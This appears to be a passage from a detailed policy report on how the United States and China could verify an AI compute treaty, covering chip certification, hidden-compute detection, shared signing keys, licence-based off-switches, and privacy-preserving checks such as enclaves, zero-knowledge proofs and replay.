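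A company seeking a Common Criteria certificate normally pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to please it. Its government could put pressure on it too, or the manufacturer could submit clean samples and ship altered chips. Aarne and Petrie would guard against this by having someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, and by assigning batches to test sites at random. They would also examine about one finished device in 1,000 more thoroughly. If inspectors can always recognise an altered device, the chance of catching at least one rises with the number altered:

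| Altered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing the devices to customers at random. If someone slipped 100 altered devices into a million, a customer that bought 10,000 would receive one on average, and the attacker could not choose which customers received them. This would make it harder for a host to obtain chips it can cheat with, or for an inspector's government to send rigged chips to a particular military laboratory.

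Shared certification may be the easiest arrangement to start, because a certifier can test products from both TSMC and SMIC without requiring anyone to change supplier. But the certifier would need confidential design documents and access to factories in Taiwan and China. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification authorities that can work across jurisdictions. China and the United States would first have to create one, and both would still have reason to test samples themselves, since Crypto AG, a Swiss supplier of encryption machines, was secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence.

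### Mutually trusted data centres

Some proposals need trustworthy hardware in only one or a few buildings. Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, describe a "neutral mutually verified data center" where inspectors could run tests on a host's secret models and records. The host and inspector would build and guard it together, preferably in a country aligned with neither. Normally, nothing could enter or leave without both parties' consent. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if someone attacked the building.

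Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), define a mutually trusted data centre as one that all parties believe is secure enough not to leak sensitive information when inspectors repeat a host's work there. That requires confidence that nobody in the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers, has planted a weakness. Scher and Thiergart think this might take years of joint work, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips were insecure.

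Joint control of the building that houses the chips makes it harder to remove secrets, but does not prove that the chips give correct answers. To check the answers, an inspector could repeat a calculation on both American and Chinese chips and compare the results, allowing for small differences between the machines. Harack and colleagues say that construction could plausibly start immediately, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They also suggest using several host countries, so that none could extract concessions by threatening to close the only site.

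States could move large amounts of ordinary AI work into such centres too. The inspectors would have fewer buildings to watch, and a state that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed abroad. That risk would strengthen the agreement, but it would also make governments reluctant to put their most important work there.

### Existing and undeclared chips

Shared hardware can report only on chips that have it, and the millions already in use do not. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by a recall to retrofit some of the chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a retrofittable system designed for rival states, but the paper is still a working draft.

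Installation alone would be a large job. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data identifying which companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each server held eight chips, technicians would have to convert about 1,800 servers a day to finish those 15.7 million in three years.

The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and about 3.4 million with other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Finding an owner does not always reveal where the chips are. A survey that used public sources to find large data centres located facilities holding only 15% of the world total.

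Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first as violations came to require less computation, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. The times below are based on an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100, about 40% of its peak.

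| Hidden H100s | Visible signs | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 1 month |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years |

One treaty proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and another would set the limit at 10²⁵. Two others would allow up to 10²⁷, and a run of that size would take 10,000 H100s about eight years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would therefore threaten the stricter agreements much more. Better algorithms would shorten training times. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so training that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years.

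Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most facilities of 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide them. Their view rests on one public study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They cannot rule out that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but a government could hide chips inside an existing factory or military base.

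Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic about the census because a few multinational companies hold most AI chips. They think a census could reduce unaccounted computing power to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards. But they accept that a government might make companies falsify their records. Baker and colleagues would also look for hidden sites through data-centre suppliers, inspections and whistleblowers, who could help even if a state spread the work over many small sites.

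If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, states would need to search for hidden stocks only when they joined the agreement. But the inspectors would need access to China's factories as well as TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. Without such checks, either country could worry that shared hardware was limiting its own chips while its rival ran undeclared ones.

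### The technology-transfer objection

Critics can also object that joint work would teach a rival to make better chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes a related danger, that inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and its vulnerabilities. But it argues that methods for proving how much computation a training run used probably have little bearing on the most advanced AI capabilities.

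Nuclear weapons provide a precedent for sharing a protective technology with a rival. According to Harack and colleagues, the United States chose to share technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Washington had an interest in the Soviet Union keeping firm control of its weapons, and the locks did not make the warheads more powerful.

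The objection is fairly weak for a separate guarantee processor made with an older process. China can already manufacture such chips, and anyone can study the open designs of OpenTitan and Caliptra. The enclosure would be the sensitive part, because each side might learn from it how to protect its own military electronics or break into the other's. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer as an export, so a joint team might need licences before starting work.

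The objection is much stronger if the processor is part of the AI chip. Engineers would need to know how the accelerator handles memory and exchanges data with other chips, and observers checking production might see methods that Chinese manufacturers are trying to develop. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from companies and governments unless someone finds a way to verify advanced manufacturing without revealing trade secrets. A separate device avoids most of this problem but is less secure than a processor built into the AI chip.

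## Who would hold the keys?

Even if the United States and China designed a chip together and inspected every step of its manufacture, the chip would still accept commands from anyone with the right keys. Three kinds of key matter most.

| Key | What its holder can do | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Sign reports in the chip's name | The chip. Nvidia's H100 has keys fused in at the factory |
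| Firmware key | Approve new firmware for every chip that accepts it | The chipmaker |
| Licence key | Allow a chip to keep running | Nobody, since leading AI chips run without a licence. CNAS proposed giving this role to the manufacturer or a regulator |

Splitting the device key between two states would not help, because the chip has to hold the whole key. Both states need to know that no copy exists elsewhere. A factory that generates the key and writes it into the chip could keep a copy, and a government that obtained that copy could forge a clean report or invent a violation. It is safer for the chip to generate its own key and release only the public half, which both states can record. The firmware and licence keys stay outside the chip, so several parties can share control of them.

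### Splitting a key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a key so that a chosen number of people can rebuild it and a smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever splits the key picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The three people each get one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

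For a threshold of t people, the line becomes a curve that t points determine:

f(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

Here s is the key and the other coefficients are random. Real systems use very large whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number, so that a share reveals nothing about the key's size.

Splitting the key would still leave rivals with two problems. Whoever splits it sees the whole key, and so does whoever rebuilds it to sign something.

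A threshold signature lets the holders sign without rebuilding the key. Each holder signs with its own share, and anyone can combine these partial signatures into an ordinary one. In a toy example where the key is 7 and signing means multiplying the message by the key, the signature on the message 5 is 35. The holders of the shares at x = 1 and x = 2, which are 10 and 13, produce partial signatures of 50 and 65. The key is twice the first share minus the second, or 2 × 10 − 13 = 7, and the same formula works on the partial signatures, 2 × 50 − 65 = 35, so nobody has to hand over a share. Anyone could find this key by dividing 35 by 5, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody can practically reverse.

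Distributed key generation removes the need for someone to split the key. Each party picks its own random line and privately sends each of the others one point on it. Each party then adds the points it received to a point on its own line to get its share of the key.

| | Point for A (x = 1) | Point for B (x = 2) | Point for the neutral party (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's line, 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
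| B's line, 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Neutral party's line, 1 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share (total) | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The shares are the same as before, so the key is again 7, the sum of 4, 2 and 1. But each party knows only its own starting number, and nobody has ever held the key. In practice the parties also publish data that exposes anyone who sends inconsistent points.

Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler way to share control of firmware. The chip stores the public keys of authorised signers and installs an update only if at least k of them have signed it. If the list holds one American and one Chinese key and k is two, neither government can install firmware alone. This suits rivals because each government can make and guard its key with its own equipment, and the signatures show who approved each update, whereas a threshold signature looks the same whichever holders made it.

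Petrie and Aarne would allow different signature thresholds for different updates. A change to a setting within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than new code. Changing the list of signers should need as many signatures as any other update, because otherwise a small group could change the list and gain control of the other updates.

### How a chip checks a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains how the off-switch made of thousands of tiny circuits, or security blocks, would check licences. Each block controls one function, such as addition or the routing of data, and works independently:

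1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner passes it to the licence issuer.
3. The issuer signs the number with the licence key and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, it adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

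The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block received two licences a day for five years, the issuer would sign about 36 trillion numbers. The chance that a new random number matched any of them would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

An attacker who opens the chip finds no secret, because the blocks contain only the public key. But that key is built into the circuits, so the issuer can't be changed during the chip's life. A thief who stole the matching private key could license every chip indefinitely, and no update could stop it. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and by requiring several parties to cooperate in signing. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against attacks that jolt the voltage or measure power use.

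The host also has a privacy concern, because a rigged chip could hide secrets in its licence requests and the host cannot tell a truly random number from encrypted data. Petrie estimates that each request sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, or a gigabyte for 100,000 chips. In another version, the block combines its identity number with a count of the licences it has used, so the host could predict every bit of the request and would notice anything extra. But this version needs about 2,000 bits of permanent memory per block for five years of daily licences, and an attacker might disable the high-voltage supply that writes to that memory.

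### Who can block and who can act alone

Suppose a signing key is split into n shares, side B holds b of them, and a signature needs t. The other parties hold n − b shares. If n − b is less than t, B can block any signature; otherwise, the others can sign without B. So no choice of numbers can protect B from being overruled and also protect the others from B's refusal.

With two shares for each rival and one for a neutral party, the options are:

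| Threshold | Smallest groups that can sign | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either rival alone | Nobody |
| 3 | Any two of the three parties | Nobody |
| 4 | The two rivals together | Either rival |
| 5 | All three parties | Any party |

With a threshold of four shares, the scheme works like dual approval, and the neutral party's share has no effect unless a rival loses one of its own. With a threshold of three, the neutral party decides every dispute between the rivals.

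Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, other states could agree on rules that slowed a type of chip used mainly in one country, or that pressured a leading AI developer to share its technology. If a change needs t of n shares, a state must hold n − t + 1 shares to block it, not n − t as they say. With five shares and a threshold of four, a state with one share cannot block a change because the other four are enough to approve it. Vetoes could also limit safety, because rules can become stricter only when the government least worried about the risks agrees.

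### What happens when nobody signs

How dangerous a veto is depends on what the chip does without a signature.

| What needs a signature | If nobody signs | What a rival can gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A firmware update, where the old version never expires | The old firmware keeps running | It can keep a known flaw in place |
| Firmware that expires | The chip stops or switches to a restricted mode | It can threaten to stop the other side's chips |
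| A licence that needs both sides | The chip stops, perhaps within days | It can make the same threat with less warning |
| A licence that any one major state can issue | The chip stops | Nothing, because the host can sign for itself |
| An order to stop | The chip keeps running | It can keep its own chips running |

If either side vetoes an ordinary update, both keep code they have already accepted, but a veto over licences lets either side switch off the other's data centres by not approving them. This is a version of the remote shutdown China feared in the H20 dispute. Petrie makes the chip stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. That problem matters less for a declared data centre than for smuggled chips, because inspectors at the data centre could see whether the host had delivered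 an order to stop.

Giving both rivals a veto over licences does not make them equally vulnerable. A state that depended less on the chips, or had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips, could refuse to sign and lose little. Aarne and Petrie describe this danger for firmware that expires, and suggest letting a smaller group extend the current version when the parties cannot agree on a new one.

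But then a state could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for a hidden data centre. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, but would again let states make demands by refusing to sign. If there were three blocs and an extension needed two signatures, any two blocs could make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest storing each government's signing key in a guarantee processor that would number everything it signed and refuse to approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

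Aarne and Petrie also mention licences that any one of several major states could issue. A chip would stop only if all of them refused to license it, so a host with a key would have no reason to fear a foreign shutdown. But the host could also license its own chips forever, so the scheme could stop a smuggler or a company but not a government breaking the treaty. The host could even claim that some chips had been lost and secretly keep licensing them. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a government had never signed something would probably require evidence from every device containing its key.

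A reserve of licences would be a compromise. In the version of Petrie's design that counts licences, the issuer knows the future requests and could sign them in advance. A host with enough licences for 180 days of work would have six months to negotiate or find other chips if its rival stopped signing. But a host caught cheating could also keep running its chips for those six months.

Nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs. Ansari's list of unsolved problems includes how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do if one does not respond, and how much delay the approvals would add. The delay seems the least serious, since a training run that lasts months can usually wait a day. An unresponsive signatory is harder to deal with because the chip cannot distinguish a government that has lost its key from one that needs more time or is refusing to sign.

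### Lost keys and urgent fixes

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not decrypt the result of its own election. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, the system needed all three parts, and one trustee had permanently lost theirs. Turner reports that the association then decided to require only two of the three parts.

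Lowering the threshold makes the key much less likely to become unusable. If each of five shares had a 2% chance of being lost in a year, a key that needed all five would have about a 10% chance of becoming unusable. The chance would be 0.4% with a threshold of four and less than 0.01% with a threshold of three. These figures assume independent losses, which is optimistic when one government holds two shares. In the example where each rival holds two shares, the neutral party holds one and the threshold is four, losing one of a rival's shares would also give the neutral party a veto.

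If too many shares of a licence key disappeared, every chip that relied on it would stop for good once its licences ran out. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places. Each government could keep backups of its own shares without involving the others, and a regular test signature would show that it still had them.

Urgent security fixes create another problem because they reveal the flaws they repair. If American engineers find a flaw in the shared firmware, they have to show China the fix before China will sign it. China could then delay its signature while it exploited the flaw on its own chips, and the United States could do the same with a flaw that China found. Aarne and Petrie warn that even after both had signed, a state could wait to install the new version until its rival had done so. They suggest that the earliest firmware should expire after perhaps a month,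 with longer periods once it is more stable.

If an agreement relies only on reports, a safer rule would let either side immediately declare reports from a flawed version unreliable. Inspectors could then visit more often until both sides had approved and installed the fix. The rule would not let either side change the other's chips unilaterally.

### Withdrawal and coerced neutrals

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice. If an AI treaty gave the same right, a departing state whose chips needed joint licences would still need its former partners' signatures, and they would need its signature. To avoid this, chips could accept a notice of withdrawal signed by the host alone, report it to the other side, and lift their limits three months later. This would work only if the host could not shorten the wait by tampering with the chips' clocks.

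The remaining members would also want to remove the departing state's authority. If the chips used a list of separate keys, an update could delete that state's key, provided the remaining members could still supply enough signatures. If the chips used a threshold signature, the remaining members could issue themselves new shares of the same key, but they could not prove that the departing state had destroyed its old shares. In the example with a threshold of four, only three keys or shares would remain, so the members could neither delete the departing state's key nor issue new shares.

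If the neutral party holds the deciding share, each rival has a reason to bribe it, threaten it or secretly control it, as the CIA controlled Crypto AG. Dividing that share among five countries, any four of which could use it together, would make this harder. A rival would then have to win over four countries to sign anything without its opponent, but only two to prevent the neutral share from being used against it.

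### The internet's root key

People from many countries have long helped guard one of the internet's important keys. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that its answers are genuine. Since 2010 those signatures have depended on a single root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps it at two secure sites in the United States.

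IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to take part before anyone can use the key at a site. None of the officers may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that publishes the root records. Another seven people hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to recover it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current officers and recovery-share holders from 17 countries. One from China has held a recovery share since 2010, and a Russian served as an officer until 2023. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the representatives, explains that their presence at the signing ceremonies helps maintain public trust.

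By the veto calculation, stopping a ceremony would take refusals from five of a site's seven officers. In practice they have less power than that, because the root key isn't split among them. It is stored whole inside a tamper-resistant device, and the officers' smartcards only unlock the device. The cards all have the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its policy, and everything needed to activate the device stays in the building. The officers keep the keys to the safe deposit boxes there. They are good witnesses against secret misuse, but could do little if the American government seized the site.

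*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram the US Commerce Department published in 2008, offered a stronger form of sharing by dividing the root key itself among several operators. According to a document posted by ispam.nl (2008), VeriSign proposed sharing control among the organisations that run the internet's root servers, partly to answer international concern about who controlled the key. These organisations would have approved a year's worth of signatures in advance, according to a summary by the Internet Governance Project.

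The system ICANN adopted also signs up to 180 days ahead, so a cancelled ceremony does no immediate harm. Changing the key takes much longer. The newest key appeared in January 2025 and came into use in October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) says the change went as planned, although ICANN was investigating reports of problems on some systems. The first change happened a year late, in October 2018, because of confusing signals from the root servers, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018). Computers that use the DNS can still learn a new key through software, which a chip with a key built into its circuits cannot do.

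ICANN has also resisted political pressure. When Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's internet domains after the 2022 invasion, ICANN refused and said it had no authority to impose sanctions, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. An order from the US government would be harder to refuse, since ICANN is subject to American law.

Governments also have less reason to withhold a root signature than a chip licence. Everyone relies on the same root signatures, so a government that blocked them would harm its own internet users. But a licence issuer can refuse to license one rival's chips while keeping its own chips running.

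### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip also had split keys, but one government controlled both parts. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting the authorities listen with legal permission. The NSA designed its encryption method and kept it secret. Each chip had its own key, with one part held by the American standards agency NIST and the other by the Treasury Department. Investigators needed both parts to decrypt calls from a given phone.

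This protected users against a thief or a dishonest official at one agency, but it didn't protect foreign buyers against the American government, because both agencies answered to the same president. In the veto calculation, n and t were both 2, and b was zero for everyone outside the US government.

The chip also failed the authorities, because users could defeat the access it was meant to give investigators. It sent an extra block of data with each call so that investigators could identify the chip and recover that call's key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip tested this block with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then make an encrypted call that investigators could not decode. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the plan had effectively ended by 1996.

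An American law that split a licence key between the Commerce Department and Nvidia would repeat the Clipper chip's arrangement for a Chinese host. China would hold no part of the key, and both holders would be subject to American law.

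## How can a chip prove compliance without revealing its work?

Sharing the keys limits what anyone can make a chip do, but it doesn't limit what the chip's reports reveal. An inspector may need to confirm that a cluster trained no model above an agreed limit. The host could show this by handing over its training records, but those contain most of what it wants to keep secret.

Different rules put different secrets at risk:

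| Claim | What would prove it outright | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| This cluster trained nothing above the limit | A full record of every job | Algorithms, model sizes and military projects |
| The training data contained no code for cyberattacks | The data | The data itself, including personal or intelligence material |
| This model passed a safety test before release | The model and the test | The host's weights and the inspector's questions |
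| These chips did only civilian work | Every program and its users | Customers and their business |
| The declared chips are still in place | A visit or a location check | The sites of sensitive facilities |

The first claim is especially hard to prove because it covers everything the cluster did. A host can prove that one run stayed below the limit by showing that run, but it has to account for all its chips to prove that no run exceeded the limit.

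### Shavit's proposal

Much of the later work on this problem builds on a scheme by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The host shows that it did not carry out a forbidden training run by proving which runs it did carry out:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. If the host knew the moment in advance, it could swap in false weights.
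2. The firmware stores a hash of the copy on the chip, and the host keeps the copy.
3. The host also keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the host which transcript explains each one.
5. The two sides repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript really leads to those weights.

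A host with 100,000 H100s could secretly spend a year on a run of about 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy 314 chips at full speed. A randomly chosen chip would have a 0.3% chance of being one of them and, if it were, a 95% chance of having stored at least one hash in the previous 30 days. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, 60 would be enough. Only hashes made after the run passes the limit are incriminating, so these odds apply to runs that reach twice the limit.

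Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

The scheme's firmware has no simple way to tell AI training from the climate models and other scientific work that also run on AI chips, so Shavit would exempt some chips. Shavit accepts that a host with unlimited physical access can defeat signed firmware and attestation, so inspectors would look for physical damage, perhaps after the host had moved the chosen servers to a neutral site.

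The fifth step creates the privacy problem because whoever repeats the training needs the data and the weights. The host and inspector could run this check in a trusted execution environment or in a building they both guard, or they could replace it with a mathematical proof.

### Attestation from a trusted execution environment

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains the first method with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts a published program in a protected area of a chip. The program accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. The chip encrypts the program's memory with a new temporary key and signs a hash of the software. Both millionaires check the hash before sending their balances over an encrypted link.

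Under a treaty, states could use the same arrangement to check a host's training log against an agreed limit, or to run an inspector's test on a host's model. Protecting the work slows an H100 by less than 5%, so the host could use this method all the time.

Both sides have to trust the chipmaker, which builds in the secret key and writes the lowest layers of firmware. Trask and colleagues say the protection fails if the chipmaker and the company running the computers collude. An American inspector checking Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre would have to assume they might collude, since Beijing could order both companies to cooperate.

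In 2025 researchers with physical access to the machines broke commercial trusted execution environments. A cloud customer can partly rely on the cloud company to keep attackers out of the building, but under a treaty the host owns the building and is the most likely attacker. It could try to sign false reports or read the inspector's secret test questions. The host would have to break into many chips to fake the reports of a large training run, which random inspections might reveal, but it would need to break into only one to read the questions. Moving the test to the inspector's building would let the inspector try to extract the host's model.

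In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers this technology good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it for state secrets. Its designers did not build it to resist a determined attack by the United States or China.

### The OpenMined demonstrations

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the method with the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own, and the institute used five rows of a biology dataset instead of its secret questions.

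A researcher wrote the test using invented versions of both files. The two organisations read and approved the code, then sent the real files to a protected area on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The code showed the outside researcher the model's whole architecture. The system did not give either organisation the other's file, and only the researcher who started the test received the result. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Most of that time went on agreeing what to run, and moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

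OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not protect any real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a later trial that did, in which outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The trial hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

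The evaluators still had to trust Google heavily, because it owned both the cloud and the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Removing all of Google's private code from the software that ran the model was too much work, so the evaluators could not inspect everything. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system bit for bit.

These trials are good evidence that two willing organisations can agree on code and share only a result, but nobody in them was trying to break the protection, so they are weak evidence that hostile states could do the same. A Chinese host would also be unlikely to accept Microsoft, Google or Nvidia as the party that vouches for the machine.

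### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on sealed hardware. The host publishes a commitment, which fixes a model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights turned a particular input into a particular output. The inspector can check the proof on its own computer without receiving the weights.

The proof works by turning the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the check uses a point chosen at random from N possibilities, a false equation passes with a probability of at most:

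P = d / N

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses about 2¹²⁴ possible points for these checks, so a false equation has almost no chance of passing, even if d is large. The verifier can therefore run a few random checks instead of repeating billions of multiplications. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover also mixes in random values that hide the real ones.

By late 2026, such systems can handle large models, at least for inference (running a finished model). Solberg compares Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve system. For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

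| System | Largest model in its tests | Proving speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion, with 16 billion active for each token | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026, for training | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge | Yes |

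Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to perform it. Each proof also reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

Random sampling makes these proofs affordable. If proving an answer costs 50 times as much as producing it, proving one in every 1,000 of its model's answers would raise a host's bill by 5%. If the host had used the wrong model for 1% of answers, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The host must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the inspector will choose.

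Proofs of training are further from practical use. At the speed zkLLMPoT reached with its largest model, one machine would need about 8,000 years to prove training on a trillion tokens, so a proof of a large training run would also have to rely on samples.

Song objects that most of these systems do not prove what the host ran. Ordinary AI chips round their results in ways that are awkward to prove, so the systems substitute a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's substitute has the same most likely next token as the original model 86.3% of the time. A host would have to use the substitute for its real work or prove a slightly different computation from the one it ran.

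Song's own system checks the original calculation, but it has to tolerate some errors. At its default setting, a host could skip almost half the computation and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would take 2,073 random checks instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. So far Song has produced full proofs only for much smaller models, including a 0.6-billion-parameter model whose proof took 450 seconds.

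Hosts can also produce proofs faster by revealing more. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) records a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one for a 7-billion-parameter model. But each proof from the faster method discloses some of the model's weights and internal values, which a state might not accept for a military model.

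Even a perfect proof covers only the job the host chose to prove. It does not show what the other chips were doing or which chip did the work.

### Replay in a sealed facility

An inspector can check the original work directly in a sealed facility, such as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe. Computers there compare the host's data and weights with the hashes its chips recorded, then repeat the work, and only the agreed result leaves the building. Harack and colleagues propose combining chip records with a sealed facility for secrets too valuable to entrust to commercial hardware.

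Replay takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the computers only have to repeat the work, not generate a proof of it. Checking a model's answers is also faster than producing them. A model has to generate its tokens one after another, but an inspector who already has the text can process all of it at once, often three to five times as fast. If a host used 100,000 chips for inference and the inspector wanted to check 1% of the output, the facility would need about 200 to 330 chips of the same type.

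The two results will not match exactly, even if everyone is honest, because chips round numbers and can add them in different orders. With three-digit rounding, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In one experiment, running the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

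Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to separate this noise from cheating. A language model gives every possible next token a score ℓ, adds random noise g multiplied by a setting T, and picks the token with the highest total. If the host and inspector use the same random seed, they get the same noise. The inspector then measures how far the host's token c falls short of its own choice v:

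gap = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓ_c + T g_c)

If the inspector's total is 5.40 for its own choice of token and 5.37 for the host's, the gap is 0.03, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens because one odd token is weak evidence.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, with about a million tokens for each set-up. Honest runs produced the same token more than 98% of the time. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%. When they secretly compressed a model's weights to four bits each, the method detected the change almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory less precisely, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

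A second version also compares short fingerprints of the model's internal values. It detected the four-bit compression from two tokens. But the fingerprints show only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. The researchers recommend using both versions for critical checks.

Results were worse when the host and inspector used different hardware. With a mixture of Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips, the standard test could not reliably detect the smallest changes to one of the three models. Matching the hardware solved this. A sealed facility for checking Huawei chips might therefore need Huawei chips, which the inspector would have to trust to repeat the work correctly.

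DiFR requires the model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a secret model without something like a sealed facility. The experiments also focused on faults and ways a company might save money. A state hiding a training run could serve its declared model perfectly on some chips while training a forbidden one on others.

Replaying training raises the same rounding problem, and small differences can grow as training continues. The inspector can limit this growth by starting from the intermediate weights in Shavit's transcript and repeating only a short segment of the training.

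### Cost, leakage and trust

| Method | Extra cost | What the inspector learns | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Under 5% | The result and any code it reviews | The chipmaker, and the chip's resistance to physical attack |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Roughly 40 to 90 times the original work, for the part proved | The agreed claim | The mathematics and the checking software |
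| Sealed replay | Up to the original cost, for the part repeated, plus the building | The agreed result | The guards, the building and the machines inside |

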